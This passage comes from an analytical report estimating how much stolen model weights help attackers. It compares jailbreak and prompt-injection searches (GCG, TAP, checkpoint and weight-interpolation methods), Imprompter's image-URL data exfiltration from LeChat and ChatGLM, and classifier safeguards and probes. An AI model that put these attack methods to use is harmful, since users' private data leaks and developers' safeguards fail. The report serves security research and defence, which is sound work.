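Attack success rates on Vicuna vary widely even within the work of Wertheizer and colleagues. One table gives 5% for suffixes built on Vicuna's own weights and another gives 17%. A third test used a different implementation of GCG, also with 500 steps and 20-token suffixes, and their defence lowered the success rate by 32 points. The new implementation must therefore have succeeded on at least 32% of requests to undefended Vicuna. If the best surrogate's rate had stayed at 25%, the change of implementation alone would have moved the attack using Vicuna's own weights from 8 points below the surrogate to at least 7 points above it.

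Llama-3-8B is a clearer example of a weak search. In the first of the paper's tables, GCG succeeded on 5% of requests both with the model's own weights and with the best surrogate. In the same study, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which needs no weights, succeeded on 50% of requests to the same undefended model. In another study, IRIS, the search that also suppresses refusal, reached 58% with the weights of Llama 3 8B. Wertheizer and colleagues take the 5% as a sign of strong safety training that resists even an attacker with the weights, but these higher rates show that it reflects the limits of GCG. The zero gain is therefore almost no evidence of how much Llama-3's weights can help an attacker.

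### What a few steps on the target add

In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) studied defences that train a model to ignore prompt injections. One of these, SecAlign, rewards the model for following the user's instructions and ignoring any in the data it is processing. The researchers planted an instruction to print the word "Hacked", added an optimised suffix, and counted the attack as successful if the answer began with that word.

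On a Llama-3-8B model with SecAlign, ordinary GCG succeeded on only 6% of 50 prompts, even with the model's own weights. The researchers raised this to 88% by using checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. They found a suffix that worked on the model before its SecAlign training, then started the search on each checkpoint from the suffix found on the previous one, through about 100 checkpoints to the finished model.

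The starting point made most of the difference, since the method changes nothing else about GCG. Running ordinary GCG for the same total number of steps raised its success rate only from 6% to 12%. Starting from a suffix that had worked on another prompt gave 16%, and three published improvements to the algorithm gave between 2% and 16%. With the same weights, the measured success rate ranged from 2% to 88% depending on the search.

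An outside attacker won't have the target's checkpoints, but can train a surrogate and save checkpoints of that. Yang and colleagues tested this against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model that Meta built from Llama-3.1-8B with a newer version of the SecAlign training. Their surrogate was the Llama-3-8B model with the original SecAlign. They optimised one suffix on the surrogate for ten prompts and sent it to the target unchanged. They also refined it on the target's own weights:

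| How they built the suffix on the surrogate | Sent to the target unchanged | After refinement on the target's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCG | 0% | 0%, after 5,000 steps |
| Through the checkpoints | 63.9% | 78.3%, after 5 steps |

In this test, the target's weights did not help an attacker who started from an ordinary GCG suffix. An attacker who started from a good surrogate suffix already had most of the available success, and five steps on the exact weights added about 14 points. Each step took about three seconds per prompt on one data-centre chip, so five steps on ten prompts would have taken a few minutes.

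The two rates in the bottom row seem to come from slightly different test sets. The 78.3% is for 198 prompts that the researchers kept out of the search. The 63.9% seems to be for 208 prompts, because 133 successes out of 208 gives that rate, no whole number out of 198 does, and the published margin of error also fits 208. The ten extra prompts are probably the ones the researchers used to build the suffix. If so, the suffix's success rate on the other 198 was between 62.1% and 67.2%, depending on how many of those ten it worked on. The exact weights therefore added between 11 and 16 percentage points, so the mismatch doesn't change the result much.

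The choice of surrogate mattered far more. Suffixes from defended versions of Mistral and Qwen never worked on Meta-SecAlign-8B. An attacker with only those surrogates would have gained much more from the target's weights, if they also had a search that could exploit those weights.

Yang and colleagues show one way to build such a search without any saved checkpoints. Given the weights of the original model and of the defended one, an attacker can construct intermediate models:

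W(t) = (1 − t) × W(original) + t × W(defended)

Here t rises from 0 to 1, so at t = 0.5 every weight is halfway between its value before the defence and its value after. The researchers built 51 models along this line, counting both ends, and searched through them in order. The final suffixes succeeded on 90% of 20 prompts to the defended Llama-3-8B model, about as often as with real checkpoints. The method also needs the original weights, which anyone can download for Llama-3. The developer of a closed model normally keeps every version private, so a thief would need to take earlier versions as well as the final weights, but could then do better than the usual white-box tests suggest.

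The 14-point gain also matters less to an attacker who has several targets and needs only one success than to an attacker with one particular victim. Suppose an attacker plants the same injection where three users' assistants will read it. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one success is 95.3% with the surrogate's suffix and 99.0% with the refined one, a gain of under 4 points.

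These rates would probably be lower for a more complex task, since making a model print one word is an easy goal. When the researchers switched from the original kind of prompt to a dataset with more varied instructions, the success rate of a suffix built on the defended Llama-3-8B model's own weights fell from 75.3% to 40.0% on that model.

### What a thief gets that a customer does not

A copy of the target is useful in three ways. The attacker can test attacks on the right model, can see signals from inside it, and can make any number of attempts in private. A customer with an API account can also test on the right model, although the owner may be watching. To estimate what theft adds, one can split the gain in two:

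gain = [q(T) − best s(S→T)] + [s(T→T) − q(T)]

Here q(T) is the success rate of the best attack someone could develop by querying the target T without access to its weights. The first bracket is what the attacker gains by working on the target instead of a surrogate. The second is what the weights add beyond that.

In Wertheizer and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B, the best surrogate attack succeeded 5% of the time, and TAP, which worked on the target directly, succeeded 50% of the time. This 45-point difference is probably larger than the gain from working on the target, because the surrogate attack used strings and TAP used readable prompts. Readable prompts built on a surrogate might have done better than 5%. GCG with the exact weights did no better than TAP. IRIS reached 58% in the other study, which would put the gain from the weights at 8 points, but the two studies used different requests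 and judges.

On Qwen3-4B, Hofer and colleagues' readable injections beat GCG's strings without using the weights. The injections came from TAP, in which one language model writes candidates, a second scores how close the target came to obeying, and the next round builds on the highest-scoring candidates. For attacks meant to work across many tasks, TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time and GCG 24.1%. A thief can also run TAP on the stolen copy, so the measured benefit of having the weights, beyond being able to query the model, is zero here rather than negative.

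That result depended on the model that wrote the injections, which was GPT-5 in the main experiment. When Hofer and colleagues replaced it with the smaller GPT-5-mini, TAP's success on Qwen3-4B fell from 45.2% to 10.7%, well below GCG's. For attacks on single tasks, it fell only from 44.6% to 36.6%, still above GCG's 23.0%. GPT-5-mini sometimes refused, and it sometimes wrote an injection that warned the target not to trust it. An attacker without a capable model to write the injections, or whose model refuses to help, may therefore get more from the weights.

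TAP's advantage also varied by task. On the Slack tasks, its single-task attacks succeeded about two-thirds of the time. On office tasks such as email and file management, GCG's universal attacks did at least as well as TAP's. The researchers suggest that those tasks give an attacker fewer chances to persuade the model and may suit a search over tokens better.

### How much the gradients contribute

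Hofer and colleagues tested how much GCG's gradient shortlist helps by running the same search with randomly chosen swaps on the Slack and office tasks. The random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the gradient version about 25%. When they counted a task as compromised if any of several attempts worked, the figures were about 67% and 50%.

The test covered only 40 combinations of task and attacker's goal, so random swaps may not really be better. But the gradient clearly helped little, probably because it predicts the effect of whole-token swaps poorly. Token placement had a bigger effect on the office tasks. Strings with 15 tokens before the attacker's instruction and 15 after succeeded about 14% of the time, compared with 3% when all 30 came after it.

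The random version still scored every candidate by the probability of the desired opening. An attacker with the weights can always calculate that probability, but a customer may not be able to see it.

Yang and colleagues found evidence for the same conclusion when they combined their checkpoint method with BEAST, a search that uses a model's probabilities but no gradients. On the defended Llama-3-8B model, BEAST alone failed on all 20 prompts, but with the checkpoints it succeeded on 80% of them. The checkpoint method evidently doesn't depend on gradients, though the attacker still has to run every intermediate model.

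Other internal signals may help an attacker more than gradients do, since IRIS, which also uses activations, did far better than GCG on Llama 3 8B. The Qwen3-4B study doesn't show whether a search using activations would have beaten TAP, because GCG was the only attack in the study with internal access.

### Why internal changes do not pass through a text interface

A copy of the weights also allows attacks that no customer could carry out. In an embedding attack, as with a soft prompt, the attacker adjusts the prompt's vectors freely. Wertheizer and colleagues' defence lowered this attack's success rate on Llama-3-8B by 28 percentage points, so the attack must have succeeded at least 28% of the time on the undefended model, compared with 5% for GCG. On the two 14-billion-parameter models, it still succeeded 40% to 88% of the time with the defence in place.

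These high rates are weak evidence of how well an attacker could do against a deployed model that accepts only text. The server splits the text into tokens and looks up each token's vector in a fixed table. If the table has 32,000 entries, each position in the prompt can hold only one of those 32,000 vectors. A search that can adjust the vectors freely will almost always end up with vectors that aren't in the table.

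Suppose a model had three tokens, with the vectors (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), and the search ended at (1.5, 1.5). No text produces that vector. The nearest token is at (0, 0), and the model may respond to it quite differently. In a real model the vectors have thousands of dimensions, and the attacker would have to replace the vector at every position with that of a real token.

This obstacle is separate from transfer between models. The deployed model has the same weights as the stolen copy and would react to (1.5, 1.5) in the same way, but the attacker can't submit it. Embedding attacks can show a developer that a defence is weak, and a thief can use them to get harmful answers from the stolen copy. These attacks shouldn't count towards the gain from exact weights in an attack on the deployed service.

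Even a sequence of real tokens can change when it is sent to the target as text. A search might choose the tokens "un" and "do", for example, but a server that receives "undo" might read it as a single token. Hofer and colleagues discarded every candidate that didn't produce the same tokens when converted to text and back. They also allowed only printable characters, so that the string would pass unchanged through the file formats in which agents receive data. Without these checks, a string may work on the attacker's copy but fail on the service, even though the weights are identical.

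### What private attempts are worth

GCG tries far more candidates than TAP. In the tests by Hofer and colleagues, each GCG search ran for 800 steps with 256 candidates per step, or about 205,000 candidates. With their TAP settings, a single-task search would test roughly a hundred. An API provider would easily notice a customer sending 205,000 similar injections, but a hundred ordinary-looking requests would attract much less attention.

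Private attempts are therefore most valuable for optimised strings. They help less with readable attacks, but an attacker with a copy of the model can still run the whole attack many times, see which versions work, and send only the best one. A universal TAP search tests each candidate on 18 different tasks, for a total of nearly 2,000 runs of the agent. The scores that guide the search are also unreliable. On Qwen3-4B, nearly half of the attacks that the scoring model marked as successes failed when the researchers checked the simulated accounts.

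Rehearsing attacks on GPT-5's weights could make a large difference. Universal attacks that TAP built by querying GPT-5 succeeded in only 4.7% of runs, but over repeated attempts they worked at least once on 30% of the task combinations. An attacker with the weights could find the vulnerable combinations in private and attack only those, instead of mostly failing and possibly giving the owner time to react. The study doesn't show how reliably the best injections would then work.

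Compute still limits how many attacks a thief can try in private. One universal GCG search on Qwen3-4B took about 22 hours on an H200, a high-end data-centre chip, while universal TAP took 2.4 hours. Qwen3-4B is a very small model, and running the same search on a leading closed model would need far more hardware.

### A range and its conditions

For a GCG-style string that the attacker sends once, most gains from using the exact weights were between about 10 and 45 points over the best surrogate tested, as long as the search could break the target and the surrogates left room for improvement. The gain was 30 points on Mistral-7B and 11 to 16 on Meta-SecAlign-8B. Tan and colleagues compared GCG on a fine-tuned model's own weights with GCG on its parent's, and most of the gains they measured were also in this range. All these targets were open models, most with about 7 billion parameters.

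The gain from having the exact weights shrinks towards zero if almost any attack works on the target, if the attacker has a very closely related model, as with Starling and OpenChat, or if the attacker needs only one success across many tries or many victims. The gain can exceed 45 points when the search on the target is very effective and the attacker has only a few surrogates, as on Vicuna, where it was 66 points. For the image attacks that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, the gain was close to the maximum possible.

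Stealing the weights adds less if the attacker can also query the target and has a capable model to write readable attacks. On Qwen3-4B, GCG, which uses the weights, added nothing to what TAP achieved through queries, though a better search might have. That result may not hold for models that resist readable attacks. TAP succeeded in fewer than 5% of runs against GPT-5, so access to its weights could add up to 95 percentage points, but we can't tell from results on small open models how much of that an attacker could gain.

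## What does a deployed service have that its weights do not?

The studies that measured how much exact weights help an attacker used open models that the researchers ran themselves. A company that deploys a model surrounds it with other software, which a thief who copies only the weights doesn't get. An attack that succeeds every time on a stolen copy can therefore still fail on the service.

### What a thief of the weights would be missing

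| Part of the service | What it does | What someone with only the weights would know |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions before each conversation | Only what they can guess |
| Tool software | Carries out commands the model writes, such as opening a web page | Often the format of the commands, because the model learned it in training, but not which commands the software blocks |
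| Input and output classifiers | Check requests and answers, and block harmful ones | Nothing, unless they took the classifiers too |
| Account monitoring | Looks for customers who behave suspiciously | Nothing, and attacks on a private copy never trigger it |
| Sampling settings | Control how much chance affects the choice of each token | Not the settings, but there are few plausible values |
| Routing | Sends different requests to different models | Not which requests reach the stolen model |
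| Silent updates | Change the model without notice | Not when the copy stops matching |

Some of these gaps matter more for prompt injection than for jailbreaks. Someone who jailbreaks a model through an API usually writes the system prompt and can often set the temperature. An attacker who plants a prompt injection for another person's assistant controls neither and may not know which tools the assistant has.

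A thief who tests an attack on a private copy of the model can overestimate or underestimate its success if the service uses different sampling settings. Suppose an attack gives an agreeing first word a probability of 60% and a refusal 40%. At temperature zero, the copy always picks the likelier word, so the attack appears to work every time. A service running at a temperature of 1 would refuse 40% of the time. If the probabilities were reversed, the attack would always fail on the copy but would get an agreeing start from the service 40% of the time. Even matching the settings doesn't guarantee identical behaviour. Angell and colleagues point out that GPT-4's answers varied at temperature zero.

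Routing requests among several models limits how often an attack can succeed. If 70% of requests go to the stolen model and the attack works only on that model, it can succeed on at most 70% of requests.

### Attacks tried on live chat products

*Imprompter* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2024) is the closest real test of attacking a service with stolen weights. The researchers built attacks on open-weight models from two developers, then tried them on the same developers' chat products. They used Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, to attack Mistral's LeChat, and GLM-4-9B to attack ChatGLM.

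In this scenario, an ordinary user copies a strange-looking prompt from a website, or the user's assistant reads it there. The prompt makes the assistant pick out information from the conversation and write a command to display an image from the attacker's server, with the information in the image's address. The attacker receives the information when the user's browser requests the image. The researchers found the prompts with an adapted version of GCG, which started from a rough instruction in plain English and swapped tokens until a person could no longer tell what the instruction did.

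One set of prompts leaked keywords from general conversations. Another leaked personal details from 25 conversations about such things as job and visa applications. The table shows how often the model wrote a working command, and what share of the leaked terms were correct:

| Attack | Working command, private copy | Working command, live product | Correct terms, private copy | Correct terms, live product |
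|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeChat, keywords | 90.0% | 84.7% | 87.2% | 70.1% |
| LeChat, personal details | 100% | 100% | 79.8% | 70.4% |
| ChatGLM, keywords | 89.6% | 99.0% | 77.1% | 62.5% |
| ChatGLM, personal details, first prompt | 92.0% | 96.0% | 48.1% | 0% |
| ChatGLM, personal details, second prompt | 90.1% | 92.0% | 39.3% | 34.7% |

The attacks produced working commands about as often on the live products as on the private copies. The drop from 90.0% to 84.7% on LeChat could be chance, since the researchers tested only 98 conversations there, once each. The leaked information was less accurate on the products. Fu and colleagues think this is because the products' answers often contain code blocks, search results and charts, while they had optimised the attacks on plain-text conversations.

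Optimising the prompt also helped on LeChat. The optimised prompt produced a working command 100% of the time on both LeChat and the private copy, while asking for the personal details in plain English produced one 44% of the time on LeChat and 40% on the private copy.

The paper's abstract gives a success rate of nearly 80% for the attack on personal details in LeChat. That figure seems to come from the private copy, where 79.8% of the leaked terms were correct. On LeChat itself, 70.4% were correct. The attack there leaked about 41% of the personal details in each conversation, or roughly three out of seven.

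The first ChatGLM prompt shows how a private test can mislead an attacker. ChatGLM wrote a working command 96% of the time, but the command contained a piece of the prompt and never any personal details. The second prompt did better on the product in one respect, leaking 63.0% of the personal details there and 16.8% on the copy.

These differences probably arose because GLM-4-9B wasn't the model behind ChatGLM. Fu and colleagues didn't know which weights either product used and assumed they were close to the open releases. After seeing the results, they suspected that ChatGLM ran a much larger and substantially different model. They had no such doubts about LeChat, where the model they tested was also called Nemo. The LeChat results are therefore the better guide to what a thief could do. They suggest that an unknown system prompt alone is not much of an obstacle, but they come from two prompts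 on one product in 2024.

Fu and colleagues told Mistral about the attack on September 9, 2024. Mistral rated it medium severity, and on September 13 it stopped LeChat from displaying images from outside addresses. The researchers confirmed that the fix worked. They told the ChatGLM team on September 18, but needed several attempts to get through. That team had only just started on the problem when the researchers finished the paper in October.

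Mistral fixed the problem by stopping LeChat from carrying out the command, without changing the weights. On a private copy of Mistral Nemo, the attack would have looked as successful as before, because the model would still have written the command. Meta's assistant already had a similar protection, since its software removed any web address the model generated. Fu and colleagues therefore built their own agent on Llama-3.1-70B, where the attack produced working commands about 80% of the time. Someone with Llama's weights could have matched that rate and still leaked nothing through Meta's product.

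### Not knowing what the user will ask

An attacker who plants an injection in an email seldom knows what the user will have asked the assistant to do when it reads it. Hofer and colleagues measured how much this matters by comparing TAP's single-task injections, built for a known request, with its universal injections. The universal search used only office, banking and Slack tasks, but the 80 test combinations included 20 travel tasks.

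On average, knowing the task made almost no difference. Universal attacks succeeded 45.2% of the time on Qwen3-4B and single-task attacks 44.6%. On GPT-5 the rates were 4.7% and 4.5%. Over repeated attempts on GPT-5, the universal attacks worked at least once on about twice as many combinations as the single-task attacks. One reason may be that the agent's context already contains the names of its tools, the format of its commands and the state of the user's accounts, so an injection can direct the agent to use this information without the attacker having to supply it.

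That average includes travel tasks, on which the universal attacks never succeeded against GPT-5. Travel tasks made up a quarter of the test, so the success rate on the other three kinds must have been about 6%. On Qwen3-4B, universal attacks worked nearly as well on travel tasks as on familiar ones. This may be because the claims of authority that worked on Qwen3-4B suit any setting, while the injections that worked on GPT-5 had to fit the user's task.

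The travel tasks may also have been harder to attack in general. On Qwen3-4B, a plain instruction almost never worked there. If single-task attacks on GPT-5's travel tasks also failed, leaving travel out of the search would explain little of the 0%.

Attacks built with the weights may weaken more in an unfamiliar setting than attacks built without them. On Qwen3-4B, universal GCG strings lost more of their success on new tasks than universal TAP injections did.

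All these attackers knew more than someone who had stolen only the weights would. Hofer and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the agent's prompt templates, tools and command format, leaving only the user's task and data unknown. Their results therefore don't measure how much an unknown system prompt would hinder an attacker.

### Classifiers around the model

For requests about weapons, the classifiers are probably the most important part of the service that someone who stole the main model's weights would lack. A separate classifier has its own weights, and text that makes the main model write a harmful answer doesn't necessarily keep the classifier from flagging that answer.

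*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to protect its Claude models. One classifier reads the user's input. Another reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it at any token. Both are language models trained on examples that other models generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics.

In automated tests on chemical weapons, the model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. The classifiers had not been trained on these kinds of jailbreak. They increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

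These rates allow a rough estimate of what classifiers do to the gain from exact weights. The share of attempts that the system didn't refuse fell from 86% to under 5%, a cut of at least 94%. If the classifiers block the same share k of successful attacks however the attacker built them, then

gain on the service = (1 − k) × gain on the model alone

With k at 94%, a gain of 40 points on the model alone becomes a gain of about 2 points on the service. This is only an illustration, because an answer that isn't a refusal may still be useless, and the classifiers may catch optimised strings and readable prompts at different rates. The estimate also applies only to a single attempt on a topic the classifiers cover.

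**Tests with human attackers.** Sharma and colleagues also invited 405 people to attack an earlier prototype, which refused far more harmless requests than the later version. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in an area. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, nobody got the prototype to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

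One report seemed to succeed at first, but a fault in the service had let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. Nobody could have found that fault by studying the weights, so the software around a model can also contain weaknesses that a thief's private copy lacks.

Anthropic has since replaced this design. The successor in Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, judges each answer together with the question, because attackers had found weaknesses in judging them separately. To save money, a cheap first stage checks everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive second stage. The researchers tested several versions with human attackers who tried to get eight questions answered. They counted a serious failure when one attack got more than five answers with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's:

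| System | Serious failures | Attackers' queries | Failures per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 |
| One classifier for question and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 |

The apparent halving could be chance because there were so few failures. The final version had the lowest failure rate, and in over 1,700 hours nobody found an attack that got all eight questions answered in detail comparable to an unprotected model's. The final version flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic and used less than a fortieth as much compute as the single classifier in the table.

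The developer ran these tests on its own product. Cunningham and colleagues also acknowledge that experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version in the table, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

Getting past a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. Both attacks were of a kind that had caused problems for the older system.

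DeepSeek publishes the weights of its R1 model but adds a separate risk control system when it runs the model itself. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that in the company's safety tests, R1 gave unsafe answers more than 20% of the time on its own and around 10% with risk control. Risk control also raised the share of requests refused to around 25%. These tests show how much results from the same weights can differ inside and outside a service, though they didn't involve transferred attacks.

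Outsiders often can't tell which part of a service stopped an attack. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1 gave ten times as many unsafe answers as OpenAI's o3-mini. The testers believed a policy check in OpenAI's service played a crucial part in catching unsafe inputs, so o3-mini itself may be less cautious than the comparison suggests.

The same uncertainty affects any upper limit that outsiders can set on how much a closed model's weights could help an attacker. If a filter stopped most of the failed attacks, the model's weights might help far less than that limit.

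### Should the safeguards sit outside the weights?

Angell and colleagues recommend separate classifiers because, they argue, stronger refusal training can't stop an attacker from using the target's harmless answers to improve a surrogate. They attribute this weakness to how models represent text. A developer can inspect, adjust and upgrade a classifier without retraining the main model. Angell and colleagues add that checking an answer may be easier than training a model never to write it, and that developers would no longer have to balance helpfulness against harmlessness in the main model.

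A thief may also take the classifiers. They are models with their own weights, and a company may well keep them on the same servers as the model they protect. Someone who copied both could test attacks in private against something much closer to the full service.

Cunningham and colleagues' final version is also less separate from the main model than the word "external" suggests. Its first stage is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the main model's activations as it writes:

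p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here, a is the list of activations at one token, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. A thief with the main model's weights can compute a and lacks only w and b.

Developers can replace classifiers more easily than the models those classifiers protect. With Anthropic's method, they can revise the constitution, generate new examples and retrain a fairly small model. Stolen classifiers would then go out of date sooner than stolen model weights, though some attacks that worked on the old classifiers might still work on the new ones, as happens between successive versions of a model. Account monitoring is even harder to steal in a useful form because it depends on what customers are doing at the time.

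A more basic objection is that a classifier might have the same flaw as the model it protects if, as Angell and colleagues propose, attacks exploit ways of representing text that many models share. Anthropic trained its classifiers from smaller Claude models, which makes this more plausible. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes and separate classifiers seem to pick up different signs of harm, and that combining them worked better than either alone. So the flaws don't overlap completely, but Angell and colleagues tested only models without classifiers, so their results don't measure how large the overlap is.

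Classifiers for weapons topics also do nothing against most prompt injections, because a request to forward a file or display an image doesn't involve a forbidden subject. Protection has to come from limits on what the agent's software will do, like the one Mistral added to LeChat. Such a limit blocks the leak it targets even if the attacker has the exact weights and a prompt that works on the model every time.
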